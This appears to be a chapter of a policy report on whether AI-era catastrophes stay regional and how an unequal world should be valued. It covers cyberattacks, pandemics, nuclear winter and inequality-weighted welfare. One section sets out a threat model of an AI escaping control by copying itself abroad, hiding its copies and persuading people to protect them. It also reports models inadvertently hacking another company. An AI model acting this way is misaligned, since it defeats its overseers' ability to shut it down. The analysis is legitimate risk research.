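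Infrastructure is mostly national, so its failures usually are too. In May 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down all its computer systems. Irish hospitals cancelled appointments, while hospitals in other countries carried on as normal.

Links between regions can make infrastructure safer or more fragile. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand global catastrophes in *No Place to Hide?* (2026). They note that Europe's connected grids let countries help one another, but that a blackout in 2025 still hit both Spain and Portugal. Texas has few such links. Its deadly blackouts of February 2021 did not spread across the country, but the state could import little power during the freeze.

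The review also suggests that a bypassed region might survive an infrastructure collapse better than a transformed one. Societies that depend heavily on digital technology are more vulnerable, whereas farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide could keep producing about as much food as before. Those farmers already produce less, though, so they would have less to spare for others.

### Cyberattacks and shared software

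A cyberattack on one country can easily spread to others. In June 2017, hackers hid a destructive program, later known as NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The program spread by itself through company networks, so one office in Ukraine could infect a multinational's computers worldwide. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

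Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one machine offline before the attack. That machine held the only surviving copy of data Maersk needed to rebuild its network.

In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million computers by sending its customers a faulty update. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. According to *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024), Microsoft said the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, nearly 5 percent of those scheduled. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians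 still had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage. According to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*, hardly anyone there uses CrowdStrike, and the country relies less on Microsoft than most others do. Its airlines and banks ran normally, though some foreign companies and luxury hotels had trouble. Russia and Iran, where sanctions block access to much American technology, reported no disruption.

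This is good evidence that separate technology can stop an accident at a border, but separate technology protects much less against a deliberate attack. In October 2021, a cyberattack disrupted petrol stations across Iran, although their payment network was not connected to the public internet. Being able to run essential services without computers may help more. When Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's power grid, operators went back to running it by hand, though Jehn and colleagues point out that this is harder with more modern grids.

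AI could create a larger shared weak point than CrowdStrike did. If hospitals, banks and ministries in a hundred countries rely on the same few models, one flaw could make them all fail at once. A bloc with its own models might be spared, as China was in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. But a model trained on another model's outputs may inherit some of its flaws, so Chinese and American systems could be less independent than they look.

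### A flaw in everybody's encryption

Systems that run different companies' software can still share a weakness. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A country that wrote all its own software would still have them if its programmers had used the same mathematics.

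The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. The news alone did some damage across borders. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

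A worldwide weakness in encryption could gradually become a regional one. Large technology companies can replace their encryption within months, but a health ministry with old equipment and three computer specialists may need years. If criminals or foreign spies rediscovered the weakness, most of their victims would probably be in places that had not yet switched. If nearly everyone adopts the new standards and somebody later finds a flaw in them, that weakness will also be shared.

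### Pandemics and closed borders

New Zealand's experience with COVID-19 is the best evidence that a country can keep out a disease that has reached nearly everywhere else. New Zealand already had 28 known cases on 19 March 2020, when it closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. A strict lockdown followed within a week, and by 8 June the country had no active cases, after about 1,500 infections and 22 deaths.

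Jehn and colleagues cite studies of the COVID-19 pandemic that compare many countries and territories. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, at −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 166.5 in other places. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere.

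These are correlations, and islands that excluded the virus may also have had better governments or fewer visitors. But these islands generally scored lower on an index of epidemic preparedness, so good health systems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. China and Western Australia also limited infections for a long time without being islands.

Closing the border gave New Zealand time to vaccinate most adults before COVID-19 spread widely there in 2022. But the vaccines came from abroad. A country that shut out a worse disease might wait much longer for a vaccine if the laboratories and factories that could make one were in the stricken regions.

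Someone might one day use AI to help create such a disease. If it spread silently for weeks, it could reach every country before anyone thought of closing a border. Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked possible refuges in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, but one question they left largely unexplored was whether a country could close its borders fast enough. Most countries probably could not, because they have long land borders and daily lorry traffic.

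### Hunger after a nuclear war

A nuclear war that grew out of a conflict over AI could starve people who had no part in it. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have left. The table gives three of their scenarios.

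| War | Soot, million tonnes | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain now fed to animals. They are based on 2010 populations, which total about 6.7 billion in the countries covered. In every scenario, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill.

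The number of deaths in the smallest war depends heavily on the assumption about trade. The world would still produce enough food for everyone to stay active if countries shared it evenly. People would starve because exporters kept food at home, so cooperation between governments could prevent most of those deaths. In the largest war, world crop production falls by around 90 percent, and sharing could not feed everyone.

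The models may be too pessimistic. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study for the US Congress, notes that every step adds uncertainty, including the choice of targets, how cities burn, how high the smoke rises and how people react. It considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues assume. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says scientists are divided on the subject.

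A much smaller loss of sunlight can cause hunger on other continents. The eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, cooled the world's land by an estimated 1.9 °C in 1816 and contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. So a large nuclear war could hardly be a regional catastrophe, even if its climate effects were much milder than Xia and colleagues predict.

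### Could islands serve as refuges?

Even a worldwide catastrophe would not be equally bad everywhere. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* notes that, in climate models, the effects of nuclear winter vary greatly from place to place, and some of this work suggests that islands in the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less. The sea around them holds heat, and the likely targets are mostly in the north.

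Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, looked for island nations that could still feed themselves. They reduced each island's food production by the amount Xia's models predicted and dropped any island left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed even in the worst case. They then compared islands on a dozen other factors, such as energy, manufacturing and political stability, and Australia ranked highest. It might be able to feed tens of millions of extra people.

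A modern society needs more than food, though. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so without imported fuel its tractors, milk lorries and fishing boats would eventually stop. It also makes few of the spare parts its power stations and telephone networks need. Boyd and Wilson warn in their summary of the research that the country could return to something like eighteenth-century farming if world trade ended. They admit that earlier studies of refuges, including their own, may not have given trade enough weight.

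Even New Zealand's food supply after a nuclear war is less certain than its total output suggests. The country produces a lot of milk and meat, but its current harvest of frost-resistant crops would not feed everyone. It would have to plant more of them, use greenhouses or keep its livestock alive on hardy grass.

Jehn and colleagues conclude in their review that no place on Earth could withstand every kind of global catastrophe. An island can keep a disease out more easily, but help and spare parts are further away if its power grid fails. Australia comes up most often in the literature as resilient, partly because a small group of researchers, including Boyd, who is also an author of this review, has studied it and New Zealand so closely. Australia's alliance with the United States could also make it a target. Jehn and colleagues did not consider a runaway AI, against which refuges would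 help least because software can spread across oceans.

### Damage that travels through trade, money and people

A region can escape the original disaster and still lose export customers. Suppose exports make up a quarter of a country's economy and a fifth of them go to a region that collapses. The country directly loses 5 percent of its income, which is a severe recession but not a catastrophe.

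Losing a supplier can be worse, because one missing part may stop a whole factory. According to figures that Jehn and colleagues cite, Japan lost about 30 percent of its industrial capacity in the Second World War, but its production fell by about 80 percent. If a disaster stopped advanced chip production in Taiwan, no other region could quickly replace it. Countries that relied on foreign AI to run their accounting, medicine and power grids could be in similar trouble if the companies that ran it failed.

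Financial losses spread faster than shortages of goods. The 2008 financial crisis began with American mortgages, and the volume of world trade fell by about 12 percent the following year. A country that invests abroad to share in the profits of AI will also lose money if a disaster hits those investments. Norway's wealth fund, for example, would lose heavily if American technology companies collapsed.

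Governments can turn a local shortage into a wider one by banning exports. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports to keep prices down at home. The world price roughly tripled within months, even though the harvest was good. Poor countries that import their food suffer most, and a bypassed region with little foreign currency would struggle to outbid other buyers.

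A disaster can also harm other regions when people flee it. Nearly eight million Venezuelans have left their country during its economic collapse, most of them for other Latin American countries, above all Colombia. Their arrival strained Colombia's schools and hospitals but didn't cause a similar collapse there. Harm that spreads to other regions is often serious but milder than the original disaster. It would be far worse if several large regions failed together, because they couldn't help each other or buy each other's goods.

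### An AI system outside human control

The usual argument that loss of control would be global is that an AI system is software and might be able to copy itself to computers in other countries. Shutting it down in one country would then leave the other copies running, so every government with suitable computers would have to act. One government that refused, or that thought it could use the system for itself, might be enough to keep the system running. A country that had banned AI could still be attacked from outside.

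Early signs suggest that AI systems can break into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The incident shows that a developer may be slow to notice such a hack, but it was not a case of an AI system spreading across the world or resisting shutdown.

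Advanced AI needs special hardware, which is one reason to doubt the global argument. Most phones and office computers cannot run a frontier model, and about 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Suppose each copy of a model needs 16 advanced chips that rent for $2 an hour each. A thousand copies would cost $32,000 an hour, or about $280 million a year. The system would have to find the money or steal the computing time, and a cloud company has good reason to investigate when its rental chips are busy but nobody is paying for them.

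But a thousand copies would need only 16,000 chips, less than 0.3 percent of what Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. Software improvements also tend to reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability. The AI evaluation group METR argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that there was no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale once they were capable enough. Compute needs would therefore limit how fast a system could spread and make it easier to find, but they wouldn't guarantee that anyone could stop it.

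Detection depends on how capable the system is. A clumsy one would leave unusual traffic, unpaid bills and angry customers, and its developer might contain it within days. A system much better than people at computer security could hide its copies, or persuade somebody to protect them. As in a pandemic, early action matters because every extra day gives the system more chances to establish itself somewhere else.

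An AI copied to a foreign server also does no physical harm by itself. It would need machines to control or people willing to work for it, and both are easier to find in a transformed region full of robots than in a farming district with an unreliable power supply. A limited loss of control might therefore wreck one highly automated country while its poorer neighbours suffer mostly economic damage. But a superintelligence able to build its own factories and robots could eventually reach the farming district too.

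## How should a world with such unequal regions be valued?

Two people could agree about everything that happened in a patchwork world and still disagree about whether it was better than today's. To settle this, they would have to decide how far one region's gain makes up for another's loss. Climate economists have the nearest practical experience, having spent decades adding up costs and benefits across rich and poor regions. The other evidence is ethical arguments and calculations about invented cases.

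### A world that gets six times richer

Suppose eight billion people live in three regions.

| Region | People | Income per head before AI | Income per head after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (transformed) | 1.5 billion | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| B (bypassed) | 5 billion | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| C (harmed, perhaps by losing its exports) | 1.5 billion | $5,000 | $2,500 |

Average income rises about sixfold, from $16,563 to $100,469, although four people in five gain nothing or lose.

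An average counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, proposed a measure that doesn't. The equally distributed equivalent income is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) praises Atkinson for basing the measure on explicit value judgements. The main one is a number called inequality aversion, written ε:

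equivalent income = [Σ (population share × income^(1 − ε))]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

If ε is 0, this is the ordinary average. If ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, and the geometric mean takes its place. That is the right measure if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income is worth the same. A and C each have 18.75 percent of the people and B has 62.5 percent, which gives:

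before: 50,000^0.1875 × 10,000^0.625 × 5,000^0.1875 = $11,874

after: 500,000^0.1875 × 10,000^0.625 × 2,500^0.1875 = $16,057

The world is 35 percent better off by this measure. With ε at 2, the same formula gives:

before: 1 ÷ (0.1875/50,000 + 0.625/10,000 + 0.1875/5,000) = $9,639

after: 1 ÷ (0.1875/500,000 + 0.625/10,000 + 0.1875/2,500) = $7,253

Now the world is 25 percent worse off.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Equivalent income before | Equivalent income after | Change |
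|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16,563 | $100,469 | +507% |
| 0.5 | $13,850 | $41,803 | +202% |
| 1 | $11,874 | $16,057 | +35% |
| 1.5 | $10,541 | $9,490 | −10% |
| 2 | $9,639 | $7,253 | −25% |

The verdict flips when ε is about 1.32. B's income doesn't change, and A and C have equal populations, so the verdict depends only on whether one person's gain in A outweighs one person's loss in C. When ε is above about 1.44, no gain in A, however large, could outweigh the loss in C.

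It is easier to have intuitions about a transfer than about ε. After the change, people in A earn 200 times as much as people in C. If ε is 1, it would be worth taking up to $200 from someone in A to give $1 to someone in C, and if ε is 2, up to $40,000. The flip comes at the value of ε for which this maximum is roughly $1,100.

In 2008, Richard Layard and colleagues used happiness surveys to estimate how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls with income, and found an ε of about 1.26. At that value, the example is a gain of only about 5 percent. But nobody has surveyed a society with an average income of $500,000. Money there might be worth more than the estimate implies if it could buy another fifty healthy years, and would be worth less if it bought mostly status.

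A could also remove most of the disagreement by spending half a percent of its new income to bring C back to $5,000. Nobody would then be poorer than before, and even with ε at 2 the world would be about 3 percent better off. Economists sometimes approve of a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In this example that test would leave out nearly everything at stake, because whether the change counts as an improvement can depend on whether A pays.

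### What the main ethical views say

Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Inequality doesn't make a world worse in itself, but extra money usually adds more wellbeing when it goes to the poor. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, each person in A gains 2.3 units and each person in C loses 0.7, so the world has improved. A utilitarian who thinks the benefit of extra money falls much faster as income rises will disagree. If A also used its wealth to support billions of additional happy people, total utilitarians would count their lives as a further gain.

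*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A family has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. They can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Parents who still choose the city may think inequality is bad in itself. Or they may hold what Parfit calls the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how well off others are.

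People who hold this view, called prioritarians, apply their weights to wellbeing rather than money, so the weights add to the effect of a dollar being worth less to richer people. Suppose a person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their income divided by $500, which assumes that life on $500 a year is only just worth living. Wellbeing then rises from 4.6 to 6.9 in A and falls from 2.3 to 1.6 in C. If a small benefit matters twice as much to someone with half the wellbeing, A's gain still narrowly outweighs C's loss. If it matters four times as much, C's loss counts for more than twice A's gain.

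Egalitarians care about the gap itself. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rises from 0.41 to 0.75 in the example. Parfit distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think inequality makes an outcome worse, from deontic egalitarians, who object to it only when it is unjust. He imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Half the people might be at a level of 100 and half at 200, or everyone might be at 140. A telic egalitarian can prefer the second world even though its average is lower. A deontic egalitarian has no complaint about the first, because nobody has wronged anybody. The regions in the example would know about each other, so a deontic egalitarian would ask how C lost its income and whether A could have prevented it.

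Telic egalitarians face the levelling-down objection. If a disaster reduced A and B to $2,500 as well, inequality would vanish, but nobody in C would gain and six and a half billion people would be poorer. A telic egalitarian has to say that this outcome is better in one respect, which many people find absurd.

Most egalitarians also care about wellbeing and would call the disaster terrible overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this isn't enough, because a theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks its force comes from assuming that nothing can make an outcome better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. For example, they think it is bad if wicked people flourish while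 good people suffer, even if making the wicked miserable would help nobody.

*Equality, priority or what?* (Temkin 2003) concludes that priority is no substitute for equality. A prioritarian gives C's loss the same weight whether people in A earn $50,000 or $500,000. If somebody proposed to stop AI in A without any benefit to B or C, telic egalitarians could see some reason to do it, but prioritarians could not. Both would support slowing A down to help C, if it helped enough.

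According to the sufficiency view, what matters is whether people have enough. Its implications in the example depend entirely on where the threshold is set. If it is $3,000 a year, 1.5 billion people have fallen below it, and nothing that happened in A can offset this. If it is $2,000, nobody has fallen below it, so there is nothing to regret. The view is more plausible for comparisons among people who are all well off. *Equality, priority, and compassion* (Crisp, 2003) criticises both equality and priority and bases concern for the badly off on compassion. Few people feel compassion for someone in A who earns $400,000 while the neighbours earn $600,000. But a sharp threshold ignores the difference between falling just below it and falling into famine, unless the view adds priority for those furthest below.

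John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls didn't apply the principle to the whole world. If it is applied that way, the change in the example is unjust, because the people in C are the least advantaged and they have lost half their income. Even if A restored C to $5,000, the principle would not be satisfied, since A could easily do more.

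### Is justice between countries as demanding as within them?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One chooses to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second, since both had chosen freely. Countries do owe help to societies too poor or disordered to support decent institutions, but the duty ends once those societies can manage by themselves. On this view, C might have a claim on A, but B, at $10,000 per person, probably wouldn't.

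Nagel reached a similar conclusion in 2005 for a different reason. He argued that a state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Because there is no world government that does this, he concluded that people in different countries owe one another only humanitarian aid and respect for basic rights.

In 1979, Charles Beitz argued that the difference principle should apply to the whole world. He reasoned that countries already form something like a single scheme of cooperation, because they trade, invest and make rules together, and that nobody deserves to be born in an oil-rich country. His argument would fit AI well, since leading models are trained on writing from all over the world and run on chips that no country makes alone.

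Rawls's example is a weak defence of A's position because people in B and C did not choose a leisurely life over AI. Many had no reliable electricity, and others could not buy the chips. The example is a better defence against B's claims if B had the same opportunities and turned them down. What A owes C also depends on whether A caused C's losses. Thomas Pogge has argued that rich countries help to impose trade and finance rules that harm the poor, which would violate a duty not to do harm. Even people who reject global equality usually accept that duty. But they may not think A harms C merely by making shirts more cheaply, because companies routinely undercut one another without owing compensation.

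### Climate models and the weight of the rich

Climate economists have built answers to these questions into their equations. They work out the best carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, using integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate. Some of these models, such as William Nordhaus's RICE, divide the world into regions. If such a model adds up everyone's welfare and a dollar is worth more to the poor, its best outcome involves sending money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Modellers thought that unrealistic, and many prevent it with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi.

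The weights make an extra dollar count the same everywhere:

region's weight = 1 ÷ (value of an extra dollar in that region)

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how modellers calculate Negishi weights. The modeller first runs the model without trade or transfers between regions and calculates what an extra dollar is worth in each region and period. The modeller then runs the model again, using the inverses of those values as weights. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, the weight is proportional to income. A person in A would count ten times as much as a person in C before AI, and 200 times as much afterwards if the modeller updated the weights.

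Negishi weights can reverse the conclusion about the three regions. When ε is 2 and everyone's welfare is weighted equally, C's loss outweighs A's gain by 11 to 1. With Negishi weights based on incomes before AI, A's gain outweighs C's loss by 9 to 1.

Defenders say the weights keep climate change separate from underdevelopment. Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, warned that without them climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also let a modeller find the result of a competitive market without endorsing it. Stanton objects that the models are inconsistent. They treat a dollar as less valuable to future generations because those generations will be richer, but not to people who are richer today. The weights also take the existing distribution of income as given, and few users of the models know that the models include them.

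Equity weights do the opposite and give a dollar more weight in a poorer region. Stanton notes that modellers have added them to two well-known models, PAGE and FUND. Before AI, with ε at 1, a dollar of damage in C would count ten times as much as a dollar in A.

Modellers can also rule out transfers directly, without giving the rich extra weight. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025) does this with RICE and weights everyone's welfare equally. The best uniform carbon price is then about 15 percent higher than with Negishi weights. If prices may differ between regions, rich countries pay more, poor ones pay less, and total emissions are 21 percent lower. The uniform price is higher mainly because Africa, the poorest region, has the highest damages and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred carbon price is more than twice that of the United States.

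However, Lang shows that equal weights raise the uniform carbon price only if poorer countries want a higher one, which they might not if cutting emissions cost them too much. Similarly, counting the poor equally would favor slowing AI down if poor regions mainly suffered from it, and speeding up its spread if they mainly gained from it.

The weights can also reflect a view about rights. According to *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026), different property rights, ranging from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution, imply different sets of weights. One could similarly ask whether A has a right to automate regardless of the effects abroad, or whether C has a right not to be made worse off by that automation.

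### When regions hide their own poor

Dividing the world into regions still leaves out inequality within them. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, split each of the 12 regions of RICE into fifths by income. Including this inequality raised the model's global Gini coefficient from 0.55 to 0.65.

They then varied how climate damage fell on rich and poor. In their example, two groups of equal size have incomes of $4,000 and $40,000 per person, and damage is 5 percent of total income, or $2,200 for each pair of one poor and one rich person. If damage is proportional to income, the poor person loses $200. If both lose the same amount, each loses $1,100. If damage is inversely proportional to income, the poor person loses $2,000, half their income.

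When damage was proportional to income, the best carbon price was about the same as in a model without inequality inside regions. When damage was inversely proportional to income, so that it fell most heavily on the poor, the best price was much higher. The increase was about as large as the one from replacing Nordhaus's assumptions about the future with Nicholas Stern's, the subject of a famous dispute in climate economics. Stern's 2006 review had called for much faster action. Dennig and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how damage is distributed.

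Redistribution would be a poor substitute for a higher carbon price in their model. Even in the milder case, where everyone in a region loses the same amount, bringing the best carbon price down to Nordhaus's level would require every region to tax consumption at 65 percent and return the revenue equally to its residents.

Inequality inside A matters just as much in the AI example. Suppose everyone in A earned $50,000 before AI, and only a fifth of them gained from it. The average is still $500,000, but those who gained now earn $2.3 million each. With ε at 1, the world's gain shrinks from 35 percent to about 1 percent. If only a tenth gained, the world would be 4 percent worse off than before AI.

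The verdict on the three regions flips at a value of ε between Stern's 1 and Nordhaus's 2. Both were mainly comparing generations, so their choices don't imply that Stern would approve of such a world or that Nordhaus would condemn it. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016) argue that aversion to inequality between regions need not equal aversion to inequality over time.

### What income leaves out

People care about health, freedom, safety and having a say in how they are governed, and income is a poor measure of these. To improve on it, Jones and Klenow (2016) combine consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into a single measure of welfare. They ask what share of American consumption would make a person indifferent between living as a random American and living as a random person in another country. French income per head was about two-thirds of the American level, but French welfare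 was about 92 percent, because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. Many poor countries were further behind than their incomes suggested, mainly because people there died younger.

A simple version of this approach multiplies years of life by yearly wellbeing. Under the earlier assumption about wellbeing, a 65-year life in C is worth 65 × 2.3, or about 150 units. If incomes halve, people in C would have to live to 93 to be as well off as before. Cheap AI medicine could make up for some of their loss, but probably not all of it. If people in A meanwhile live to 120, the gap in lifetime wellbeing between the regions grows far beyond the gap in incomes.

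Under this method, an extra year of life after the change is worth 6.9 units in A and only 1.6 in C, so a programme that adds a year to every life looks about four times as valuable in the rich region. Anyone who thinks a year of life matters equally everywhere would have to value health separately. Jones and Klenow also warn, in their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, that their index describes a single year and assumes that mortality and leisure stay fixed at each age. This makes it bad at capturing transitions, and an AI aftermath would be almost entirely transition for decades.

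The index doesn't measure freedom or security, so a rich police state could score very well. B's score would stay the same even if A's government became able to read B's ministers' messages and shut off the software in B's hospitals.

B's lost standing is a serious complaint for some egalitarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) notes that egalitarianism can mean not only equal shares but also that people should "relate as equals". People in A go from having five times the income of people in B to having fifty times. This gap need not be oppressive if A has no power over B, but an economy fifteen times the size of B's would have many ways to gain that power. There is little agreement on how to weigh income against independence, so it is more honest to report income, health, safety and political freedom separately than to combine them in one index that hides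 the weights.

### Losing regions together or one at a time

For people who care most about the long-run future, the chance of losing everything may matter more than present inequality. Suppose five equally large regions each have a 10 percent chance of failing permanently. The failures may be linked, so that either all five regions fail or none do, or they may be independent. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether the harm spreads.

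| Regions that fail | Probability if linked | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One | 0 | 33% |
| Two | 0 | 7.3% |
| Three | 0 | 0.81% |
| Four | 0 | 0.045% |
| All five | 10% | 0.001% |

If five regions each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the expected loss is half a region whether they fail together or independently. The chance of losing all five is 10 percent if they fail together and 0.001 percent if they fail independently. But independence raises the chance that at least one region fails from 10 percent to 41 percent.

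Someone who values each region separately, and thinks a lost region is lost for good, should be indifferent between linked and independent failures. But if any one region could resettle the others within a few centuries, humanity would lose its long-term future only if all five failed, which is 10,000 times as likely when failures are linked. Independent failures also make rescue more likely, since they usually leave healthy neighbours who can send help.

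Independent failures are also better than linked ones if each additional surviving region adds less value than the one before. For example, if value is the square root of the share of regions that survive, the expected value is 0.90 with linked failures and 0.95 with independent ones. People who care about the survival of languages, sciences or the human species often think this way, because one surviving region can preserve much of what five would.

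The preference reverses if a single failure can spoil the future for everyone, for instance because the failed region becomes a permanent military threat. A good outcome then requires that no region fails, and the chance of that is 90 percent if failures are linked but only 59 percent if they are independent.

Real failures would be partly linked. Even a 1 percent chance of a disaster that hits all five regions would raise the chance of losing everything from 0.001 percent to at least 1 percent. Anyone relying on separate regions as insurance should therefore worry most about the few dangers those regions share.

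### Can a divided future be close to the best one?

In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask how good the future would be if humanity survives. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, so having it for certain would be better than a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction.

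They think most surviving futures would fall short of this, because a single serious flaw can remove much of a future's value. In a simple model, value is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors that each average 0.5, the product averages about 0.03. The model is only an illustration, and it cannot represent futures worse than extinction. They also give the example of a future in which some people live short, natural lives while others live very long, enhanced ones, which could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself.

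Whether a patchwork could be mostly great depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, and five regions control equal shares, a future in which only one region uses its share well achieves at most about a fifth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so on this view even a perfect Milky Way would achieve a tiny fraction of the value of the best future. The region that claimed space would then matter far more than the lives of everyone in B and C. Many people would take this conclusion as a reason to doubt the view.

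If value has a fairly low ceiling instead, one flourishing region might bring the future close to it. The misery in C would then take little away, provided that the ceiling applies to the combined total of good and bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to total good and bad separately, in which case extra happiness in A soon stops adding value while the suffering in C still counts in full. In one version of this view, a future can't be mostly great if even one part in 10²² of all resources is used for bad things. That standard rules out every patchwork with a harmed region, along with nearly every other future.

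Division could also help, because nobody knows which moral view is right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, describes how groups with different values might trade. One group might want a happy, ordinary civilisation in the Milky Way, while another might want to fill the other galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible. Both could get nearly everything they want. A world of several powerful regions would preserve more moral views than a world with one ruler, which would make such trades more likely.

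Bargains work less well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for different purposes, since whatever one gets the other loses. Groups might also make threats. For example, a region that didn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a region that did care gave up some of its wealth. If it carried out such threats, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade.

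The outcome of any bargain also depends on what each side has to offer. In the three-region example, A ends up with 93 percent of the world's income, while B, which has most of the world's people, ends up with 6 percent. The future of such a world would depend mostly on what people in A happened to value, even though the world would look diverse on a map.
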